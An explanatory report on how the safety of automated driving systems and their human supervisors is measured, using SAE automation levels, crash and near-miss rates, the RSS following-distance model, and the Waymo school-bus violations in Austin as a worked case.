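# Evaluating the safety of autonomous driving decisions and of human oversight

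## Levels of driving automation and what the human does in each

Driving automation is hardware and software that together do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. It ranges from cruise control that keeps a gap behind the car in front to taxis that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. To judge the safety of such a system, an evaluator has to define what counts as an unsafe choice, find out how often the system makes one, and check whether the people who oversee it prevent harm. Those people may be customers behind the wheel, trained employees, or remote staff. Public arguments about self-driving cars often confuse these arrangements, which leads to a good deal of bad evidence.

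### One left turn, step by step

In an unprotected left turn, a car at a green light turns left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. In a conventional design, the software handles the turn in four stages: perception, prediction, planning and control.

Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and often lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Suppose the automated car is about to turn across an oncoming lane. The list includes an oncoming car 80 metres from the point where the two paths cross, moving at 16 metres per second, and a pedestrian standing at the far kerb. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. If the oncoming car holds its speed, it will reach the crossing point in 80 ÷ 16 = 5 seconds. The pedestrian may stay put or may step into the crosswalk that the turning car has to drive over. Planning compares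 the possible manoeuvres against these forecasts. If the turning car needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane, going now leaves a margin of one second, while waiting only causes a delay. Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands and keeps correcting them as the car moves.

An error at any stage can cause a bad turn. Suppose the oncoming car is actually travelling at 20 metres per second, faster than the system estimated. It arrives after 4 seconds, which leaves no margin, and the planner has chosen a collision course by reasoning correctly from the wrong speed. The turn looks reckless to a bystander, but the fault lies in perception. The engineer repairing the system needs to know that, though the turn counts as an unsafe decision wherever the error began.

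Many newer systems do not separate the stages. An end-to-end system is a single trained model, or a chain of models trained together, that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or driving commands. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes carmakers moving from explicitly programmed driver assistance to models that combine vision, language and action and generate the driving action directly. Such a model still has to cope with the oncoming car, but it may contain no readable entry for "80 metres, 16 metres per second" that an investigator could check afterwards. An evaluator has to rely more on what the car did as the stages merge more completely.

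### Who drives, who watches, who responds

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels differ in how they divide the moment-to-moment work of driving between human and system, and in who has to respond when the system fails or reaches its limits. That work consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others, but not choosing a destination.

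| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Response to failures and limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Ford BlueCruise |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when the system asks or a fault is evident | Mercedes Drive Pilot, which new models no longer offer |
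| 4 | System | System | System | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | System | System | System, on any road a human could manage | None exists |

Emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only momentarily and the driver otherwise does all the driving. At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but it can miss things, so the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the human may look away but must be awake and able to take over. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over, so if it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. The car may pull off the road, but it may also stop in its lane, which is itself risky on a fast road.

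Manufacturers design each Level 1 to 4 system for specific operating conditions, meaning particular roads, speeds, weather, hours and places. The formal term is operational design domain. A system's level is not very informative without these conditions. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but SAE International notes that a Level 3 system for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather would be much harder to build.

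A level of driving automation records how the manufacturer intends to divide the work between the human and the system, and no test or set of tests can establish it. SAE International explicitly rejects the common reading of the levels as a ranking of quality. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can offer Level 1 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on another. Misuse doesn't change the level, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still formally the person who must respond.

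A Level 2 system can do far more of the driving than a Level 3 system, as Mercedes's recent cars show. Mercedes won German approval for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, at the end of 2021 and took it to Nevada and California in 2023. According to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), it worked only up to 64 km/h, on congested highways with detailed map coverage, in daylight and good weather. Mercedes left it out of the S-Class it released in January 2026. The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, changes lanes, handles junctions and responds to traffic lights from the start of a trip to its end, but it is a Level 2 system because the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW, citing weak demand, does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series either.

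### Where the systems run in late 2026

That leaves two large groups on the road. Level 2 systems are on general sale, and General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are among the best known in the United States. Walford (2026) reported in the November *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro reached China first and that the company planned to begin early access in selected California cities in December.

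Robotaxi fleets account for most driverless operation at Level 4. Alphabet's Waymo serves 15 US markets (Walford, 2026, in the December *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). The Chinese company Pony.ai runs fully driverless commercial services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and had 2,768 robotaxis worldwide at the end of September. Hyundai-backed Motional began driverless rides on the Uber network in Las Vegas on December 2. Amazon's Zoox started driving in Santa Monica in November, with its own employees as the first riders (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*).

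The conditions in which a driverless service operates can expand or shrink within weeks. In one week of October 2026, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Two weeks later it stopped offering freeway rides (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo had opened these rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, and resumed in late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways from November 11, and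 Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Its cars still make more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

### Four jobs for a human

Four human roles matter in judging these systems, in addition to the Level 3 user, who waits for a request to take over. The left turn helps distinguish the roles.

The first is the driver supervising partial automation, an ordinary customer who must notice that the oncoming car is closing faster than the system has allowed for, and brake. Hands-free versions of Level 2 let the driver release the wheel, but the duty to watch stays the same. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two crashes involving BlueCruise, states that the driver is responsible for detecting both hazards and failures of the automation. Drivers do not always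 manage this, as both crashes showed.

Like the driver of a Level 2 car, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and intervenes when the system makes a mistake, but a safety driver is a trained employee whose job is to supervise a test vehicle. Waymo calls its safety drivers autonomous specialists. In July 2026 it was driving its new Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars with a specialist present, as a step towards operating them without one. SAE International classifies a test vehicle by what the finished product is meant to do, so a Level 4 design stays Level 4 even when someone is ready to take the wheel. This is a sensible way to classify vehicles, but it means that "Level 4 testing" can describe a car with or without a safety driver.

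A remote assistant works from outside the vehicle and does not drive it. When the car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a request to the assistant, who replies with information or advice. In one of SAE International's examples, a car has stopped for a large object in its lane. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car that it may proceed. At the left turn, an assistant might confirm that the road beyond the junction is open, but the car would still judge the gap in traffic itself.

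A remote driver judges gaps in traffic, steers, and brakes in real time over a wireless link. SAE International states that "Remote driving is not driving automation." If the connection drops, a car under remote driving loses its driver, while a car under remote assistance should be able to finish a turn or stop safely. A system that depends even occasionally on a remote human to take over when it fails is Level 3 under the SAE standard, regardless of how the company advertises it.

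### What a safety record is a record of

A crash record is direct evidence only for the software version, operating conditions and human role it covers. If any of these changes, the old record becomes indirect evidence about the safety of the new combination.

The human role is the one that people most often overlook, and a little algebra shows why it matters so much. Let *u* be the number of crashes per million miles that a system would have if nobody supervised it, and let *c* be the share of those crashes that the supervisor prevents. Leaving aside crashes that the supervisor causes, the supervised car will show

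observed crash rate = *u* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose a supervised fleet crashes once per million miles. If its drivers catch half of the crashes that would otherwise happen, the system alone would crash twice per million miles. It would crash 10 times if they catch 90%, and 100 times if they catch 99%. Only the first of these systems might be a candidate for driving alone, yet all three have the same supervised record. Determining whether an excellent record reflects the software or the supervisors requires an independent estimate of *c*, the share of crashes the drivers catch.

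Companies move from supervised to driverless operation when they remove the safety driver. Motional did this in Las Vegas after a supervised pilot that began in 2022 and more than a million autonomous test miles in the city. Those miles are useful for finding faults, but they cannot by themselves establish the crash rate of the driverless service. Driverless miles are much better evidence about driverless cars, although they also reflect any help remote staff gave.

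Changes in software and operating conditions raise the same difficulty in a milder form. Waymo's published safety analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. By December the company was serving three times as many markets, had stopped driving on freeways, and was recalling the software on more than 4,400 vehicles. The earlier miles are evidence about the new service to the extent that the software and roads are similar, and anyone who uses them that way has to argue for that similarity.

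### Events divided by exposure

Nearly every number in this subject is a rate:

rate = events ÷ exposure.

The events might be crashes, injuries or near misses. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for them to happen. It is usually measured in miles driven, though hours or trips also work. For the left turn, the natural measure is the number of unprotected left turns attempted.

Raw crash counts mislead because they leave out the distance driven. Suppose fleet A has 20 crashes in a year while driving 10 million miles, and fleet B has 5 while driving 1 million. Fleet A has four times as many crashes, but only 2 per million miles, compared with 5 for fleet B. Fleet A is therefore safer per mile, at least if the two fleets drive on similar roads and count crashes in the same way.

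The crashes and miles used to calculate a crash rate also have to come from the same driving. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It identifies 89 Waymo crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Of these, 64 happened in driverless operation. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so the driverless rate is 64 ÷ 50, or about 1.3 crashes per million miles. Dividing all 89 crashes by 50 would give 1.8, which is too high because the other 25 happened under human supervision and the 50 million miles exclude supervised driving.

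The researchers could conclude even less about the other companies. They found 50 such crashes for Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, and 10 for Zoox. Neither company had published its mileage, so outsiders could not tell whether Cruise's record of 50 crashes was better or far worse than Waymo's 89.

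## Deciding what counts as an unsafe driving decision

A safety rate is the number of events divided by the miles driven, and the number of events can change a hundredfold depending on what the evaluator decides to count.

An unsafe decision is a choice of path, speed or right of way that creates unreasonable risk or breaks a safety rule, whether or not a crash follows. No sensor records unreasonable risk, so evaluators count something easier. Suppose a fleet attempts 10,000 unprotected left turns, with these invented results:

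| What the evaluator counts | Events | Difficulty with the count |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 4 | In three, another driver ran into the waiting car |
| Crashes to which the system contributed | 1 | Someone must judge what the car should have done |
| Near misses | 30 | The total depends on where the evaluator sets the threshold |
| Broken traffic rules | 120 | Trivial and grave violations count the same |

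The fleet's rate is 4, 1, 30 or 120 per 10,000 turns, and a press release could honestly use any of them.

Crashes are the hardest measure to dispute, and police and insurers record them for human drivers too. IIHS, the insurers' research body, put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers overall but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. But a car can be in a crash without having made a bad decision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a highway, where nothing it does can guarantee that it won't be hit. An evaluator can exclude such cases by counting only the crashes to which the system contributed, but then needs a standard of correct driving.

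Traffic law is one such standard. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), which introduces a simulated test of whether planners obey road signs, warns that planners with strong benchmark scores can still break basic rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on a Chinese national competition in which a monitoring device in the car's trunk checked whether 20 automated systems obeyed traffic law. The cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic, and 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the figure does not represent ordinary driving.

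Human drivers also break rules often. *SinD 2.0* (2026), which uses drone recordings of Chinese intersections, reports red-light running by motor vehicles at 18% at one Chongqing site and crossing of solid lines before the junction at 53% at another. If an evaluator counts every violation equally, solid-line crossings will dominate the total, so the count is useful only if it separates rules by the harm they prevent.

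### Near misses and what they predict

Near misses are useful to evaluators because crashes are too rare to provide much evidence in a short time. Three near-miss measures are common.

Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept the same speed and direction. If a car travelling at 20 m/s is 25 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 25 ÷ (20 − 10) = 2.5 seconds.

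*How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines post-encroachment time as the time between the first road user leaving the crossing zone and the second arriving. In the left turn described earlier, the turning car clears the oncoming lane after 4 seconds and the oncoming car arrives after 5, so the post-encroachment time is 1 second. The turn has no time to collision because the cars miss each other if both continue as planned, so an evaluator who logged only time to collision would overlook it.

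Required deceleration, which *Ozone* (2026) includes in its traffic dataset, is the braking a road user needs to avoid a collision. If the car in front holds its speed, the required deceleration is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. In the car-following example, that is 10² ÷ 50 = 2 m/s², which is gentle. Doubling both the closing speed and the gap leaves the time to collision at 2.5 seconds but raises the required deceleration to 20² ÷ 100 = 4 m/s².

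All of this assumes that near misses and crashes have similar causes, so that more of one means more of the other. The assumption works fairly well for ranking places by danger, but much less well for predicting how many crashes will occur.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google, is the largest recent test of whether hard braking is linked to crashes. The researchers compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers accounted for road type, ramps and lanes. At one freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area with more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average California freeway.

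The link was much stronger in Virginia than in California, however, with coefficients on hard braking of 0.23 and 0.02. If the model uses the natural logarithm of the braking rate, twice as much hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. A measure calibrated in one state would therefore give badly wrong estimates in the other. The study also compares roads, not drivers. Frequent hard braking at a merge probably means the merge is dangerous, but hard braking by software may have prevented a crash.

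Researchers also disagree about which times to collision signal danger, except when the value is very low, according to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025). The paper adds that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Measurement error also makes these measures less reliable. *HERMES* (2026) cites a finding that automatically derived post-encroachment time was more reliable than time to collision, but that both were less reliable than values from true trajectories. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that near-accidents predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases that matter most to an evaluator.

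### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that turns the legal duty of care into rules precise enough to compute. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take a right of way that others have not given. It must take care where visibility is poor, and it must avoid any crash it can without causing another.

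The first rule yields a minimum following distance. In the worst case, the car in front, travelling at *vf*, suddenly brakes at *bmax*, the hardest braking the model allows for. The car behind, travelling at *vr*, takes a response time *t* to react and may even be accelerating at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *bmin* or harder. The gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

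d = vr·t + a·t²/2 + (vr + a·t)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *t* = 1 s, *a* = 2, *bmin* = 4 and *bmax* = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes. It is then travelling at 22 m/s and needs 22² ÷ 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking:

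| Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 48.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 56.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 61.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | No limit | 81.5 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 8 | 36.3 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 26.3 | 1.3 |

Many driving instructors teach a two-second gap, which is 40 metres at this speed. A car that keeps this gap is always too close under the 56.5-metre standard, but never too close if we assume it will brake at 6 m/s². So two evaluators could apply RSS correctly to the same recording and report violation rates of 100% and zero.

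Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off in setting *bmax*. A high value protects against more of what real drivers do, but with no limit, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic would stop. They want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. That seems right, since the algebra is uncontroversial but choosing values for the four parameters is a political decision.

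Under RSS, a gap below the minimum is dangerous, but it is not automatically the rear car's fault, since another car may have just cut in. The rear car must make a proper response, which means it must start braking at *bmin* or harder within *t* seconds and continue until the gap is safe again. If a crash follows, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible.

This structure makes proofs possible. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the model for cars travelling one behind another and uses a theorem prover to show that they don't collide. This guarantee fails if the model's assumptions are wrong, for example if the front car brakes at 9 m/s² and the model allowed for only 8. The distance rule also assumes that the speeds and positions it uses are correct. A car that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's speed, as in the left turn that went wrong, can calculate that it is following the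 rule and still crash.

### Reference drivers

A reference driver is a model of how a competent, attentive human would respond. The evaluator replays an event with this model in place of the autonomous system and compares the outcomes.

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, includes a model of a careful driver for situations such as another car cutting in. The modelled driver takes time to perceive the risk and more time to reach the brake, then brakes firmly. The automated system should avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. Waymo's reference driver is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. This is a stricter standard than the average motorist, whose crashes often involve alcohol or a phone.

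Whether a system passes can depend on the reaction time assumed for the reference driver. In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 m/s. A reference driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 8 + 4.6 = 12.6 metres, so a system that hits the pedestrian fails. A reference driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 12 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 4.7 m/s, so a system that does the same passes.

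Waymo used such a comparison after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. She had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

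If those numbers are right, the car braked very well. But the comparison puts the human "in this same situation", which apparently means already approaching at 17 mph, so it tests only the last-second reaction and not the choice of speed. A careful driver passing a double-parked SUV outside a school, with children and a crossing guard nearby, might have been going more slowly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in school zones at drop-off times, including whether they keep to speed limits.

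### The school buses in Austin

Every US state requires drivers in both directions on an undivided two-lane road to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo breaking this rule. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off and continued past the extended stop arm. The agency opened an investigation on October 17.

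The video prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to look through its own recordings. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, and they recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. A city without such cameras would probably have found far fewer illegal passes.

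Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall notice it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. This feature worked acceptably with the software's predictions of what other road users intended to do until a release dated August 20 changed how it made them. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

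The company decided on a fix on October 30 and installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17. It told the district on November 5 that the updates were in place. The district then counted five more passes and concluded that the updates were not working as intended. These passes are weak evidence of that, because some cars may still have been running the old software. The five appear to be among the 19, the last of which came on November 14, three days before the installation finished.

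On November 20 the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., but Waymo refused. On December 10 it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was software Waymo had finished installing in November, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, while the recall notice describes only one.

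Violations continued after that fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, and then recorded two or three more violations. On December 19 a Waymo drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. Other Waymos passed buses on January 12, after a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off, and on January 14. By mid-January the district had counted 24 passes, 19 in about 12 weeks before the fix and five in about nine weeks after it. Those nine weeks included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. The rate per school week fell by roughly half, but the numbers are too small to be sure of the drop.

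The recall notice may also fail to explain some of the earlier passes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from September 25, while the district had 19 passes on video. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, points out that in many of the videos the car never visibly stops or slows, which does not fit a car that yields and then proceeds. Atlanta's schools had counted nine passes by late January, but their count began in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames.

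Two federal investigations remain open. The National Transportation Safety Board, which can recommend changes but cannot order them, began investigating in January 2026 and has not determined a probable cause. On November 6, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the November 2025 fix was adequate. A recall query can lead to a further recall, but it is not a finding of failure. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete.

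Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, so the fix did not eliminate the behaviour. The rate may still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period since the fix has lasted nearly a year. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. That would be good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has a camera, but elsewhere there may be no citations simply because nobody was recording.

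### Why it matters when nobody is hit

In its recall notice, Waymo stresses that no collision occurred and that the car could still detect people as it drove past. A crash count would therefore be zero. A near-miss measure would also have recorded nothing whenever no child had yet stepped into the road.

Twenty-four passes without a collision are weak evidence of safety. If each pass had a 1 in 50 chance of hitting a child, a risk nobody would accept, there would still be a 62% chance (0.98^24) of no collision in 24 passes. The rule exists because a child may step out from in front of the bus too late for any driver to stop. When a car breaks the rule, that protection is lost and safety depends entirely on the remaining safeguards.

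Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in every specific situation, regardless of its average safety. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends using the average, reporting that Waymo's cars put people in harm's way 80% to 90% less often than human drivers on a wide range of measures. The average is the right figure for deciding whether a city is better off with robotaxis, but it is a poor reason to keep cars with a known fault on the road during school hours, because pausing the service for those hours would have kept nearly all of the benefit.

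### Were the cars ten times worse than people?

Waymo says its cars are better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says they are dramatically worse, "perhaps 10x", which he calls a back-of-the-envelope figure. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars. The school district had issued more than 7,000 violations in an area of about 700,000 residents, which he puts at roughly 1 per 100 human drivers.

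The result depends mostly on the choice of denominator. Another article in School Transportation News used 25 violations, just over 100 Waymo cars and 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin, and concluded that Waymo was 65 times worse. Both estimates also divide by the number of cars, although a robotaxi is in use all day while a private car is mostly parked.

A rough calculation per mile gives a much smaller ratio. Waymo had driven 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2025. Dividing 24 passes by all those miles gives 2.2 per million, which is too low because some of the miles came before the school year. If 700,000 human-driven cars each cover 1,000 miles a month for five months, they drive 3.5 billion miles and make 2 passes per million. Waymo's rate is then at least 1.1 times the human rate, 2.2 times if half of its miles fell within the school year, and 4.5 times if only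 a quarter did. Using greater Austin's 2.1 million vehicles instead raises the minimum to about 3.4 times.

So Koopman's factor of ten is probably too high per mile, though these figures cannot exclude it. They also don't support Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers, since at best they show the two about level. The company said in December 2025 that it believed its November update had made its cars better than humans around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, cited "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and said he was confident that Waymo outperformed people, but gave no rate for either group. School transport officials estimate that US drivers pass school buses illegally 42 million times a year, but this doesn't give a rate without the number of times drivers stopped.

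Austin's school police make a different comparison, between Waymo's cars and ticketed human drivers. About 98% of drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not get a second, whereas "The Waymos were not learning," assistant chief Travis Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026). Comparing repeat rates is a little unfair because the fleet is in effect one driver copied into 200 cars, and it covers more miles in a year than anyone drives in a lifetime, so repeats are far more likely. Pickford's complaint is still fair as a criticism of how slowly the cars' behaviour changed.

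Miles are still an imperfect denominator, because a robotaxi carrying passengers at midnight meets no school buses. The right denominator is the number of encounters, meaning occasions when a bus had its signals on and the law required a particular vehicle to stop. The illegal-pass rate is the share of encounters in which the vehicle did not stop and stay stopped. Settling the dispute would require that rate for Waymo's cars and for human drivers around the same buses, at the same hours, before and after November 17, 2025. Waymo's logs should contain the data for its cars, and a sample of the district's bus video could supply the data for human drivers.

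Human drivers may account for a large share of the illegal passes at some stops. On January 12 the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). NHTSA can ask Waymo for its encounter data as part of the recall query, but so far it has kept even the total number of illegal passes confidential.

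## Testing driving decisions in simulation and staged scenarios

On public roads, an evaluator has to wait until the car meets a school bus, a red-light runner or a child stepping out from behind a van. In simulation or on a test track, the evaluator can stage thousands of these encounters without hurting anyone and repeat them for every software release. But mistakes in choosing the encounters or programming the other road users can make a dangerous system look safe.

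Published papers describe two test campaigns in detail. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains the tests Waymo ran before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. A University of Michigan team tested Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system, on a digital copy of the university's Mcity test track. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method, and Part II (2026) gives the results.

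### Choosing the scenarios

Waymo built its test scenarios by systematically combining items from a list of road users, road features and manoeuvres. Its engineers discarded combinations that could not lead to a conflict or that fell outside the conditions in which its cars operate. They checked the rest against national crash databases, recordings of human near-crashes and the company's own driving logs. The logs mattered most when Waymo expanded from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to dense cities. Its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians there, and crowds of more than 20 people were about 50 times as likely in San Francisco. So the engineers added scenarios such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of them with a pedestrian or cyclist.

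The Michigan team chose 14 basic skills, such as following a car, turning right and responding to a pedestrian. These skills cover crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021.

No scenario library is complete, and before the launch Waymo tried to measure how much its own left out. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each starting from a moment when a safety driver had taken over on the road. The library had no matching scenario for 106 of them, or 25%. Many of the missing scenarios involved vehicles pulling out of parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Kusano and colleagues correctly conclude that the library already covered most of what the test fleet met, but a quarter is a large share to miss after about six years of building it. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but that doesn't show how many others remain.

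### Setting the numbers

"Another car cuts in" becomes a test only when someone sets the numbers. The Michigan version uses two numbers, the gap when the other car starts to move over and the difference in speed. With a gap of 10 metres, the required deceleration is a gentle 1.25 m/s² if the other car is 5 m/s slower. If it is 10 m/s slower, the required deceleration rises to 5 m/s², which most drivers would call an emergency.

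Liu and colleagues took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public driving dataset and graded each combination of gap and speed by how rarely human drivers had braked as hard as it required. They skipped combinations that needed almost no response and those in which nobody could avoid a crash, and tested the hardest of the rest most densely.

Waymo also avoids collecting tests that every driver passes or every driver fails. It runs its reference driver, the model of an attentive human, with several reaction times. If the slower versions crash no more often than the faster ones in a group of scenarios, that group cannot separate good drivers from mediocre ones, so the engineers add more scenarios to it.

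### Running the tests and scoring them

The Michigan team ran each case three times, because the same software can behave differently in the same situation. Autoware failed a skill if any run ended in a collision. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills, and the table shows a selection.

| Skill | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 108 | 0% | Pass |
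| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 150 | 0% | Pass |
| Make an unprotected left turn | 273 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Respond to a car turning left across its path | 297 | 55.6% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 99 | 78.8% | Fail |

A driving system can pass a test and still drive poorly. Autoware overreacted in 81% of the cut-in runs, and a car that brakes harder than other drivers expect may be hit from behind.

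A pass also covers only the cases tested. Liu and colleagues extend it to untested cases by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Their own results give a reason to doubt this. During longer simulated drives, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout after another car edged into its path, but only when the two cars stood in one particular relative position. A grid of test cases could easily step over a spot like that. (Autoware's developers fixed the fault once they heard about it.)

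The team also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on the real track, where low robotic platforms moved a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. The Tesla passed all ten cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a car that failed a quarter of such cases would pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

Waymo scores its car against the reference driver instead of requiring zero collisions. The scenarios fall into 35 groups, and in each group the car must do at least as well as the reference driver on both total collisions and collisions likely to cause serious injury. Good results in scenarios with other cars therefore cannot make up for bad results in scenarios with pedestrians. The software met this standard before the San Francisco launch.

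One release showed a weakness in this comparison. In a group of pedestrian scenarios, the new software braked earlier and harder than the previous version, which had braked lightly and passed close by. The new version had more collisions. But the reference driver starts from the tested car's speed and position, so the change affected the reference driver's results too. Relative to the reference driver, the new software was only one collision worse, and it still passed. Waymo considered the earlier braking more careful and changed nothing. That decision may well have been right, but it relied on human judgement rather than the score.

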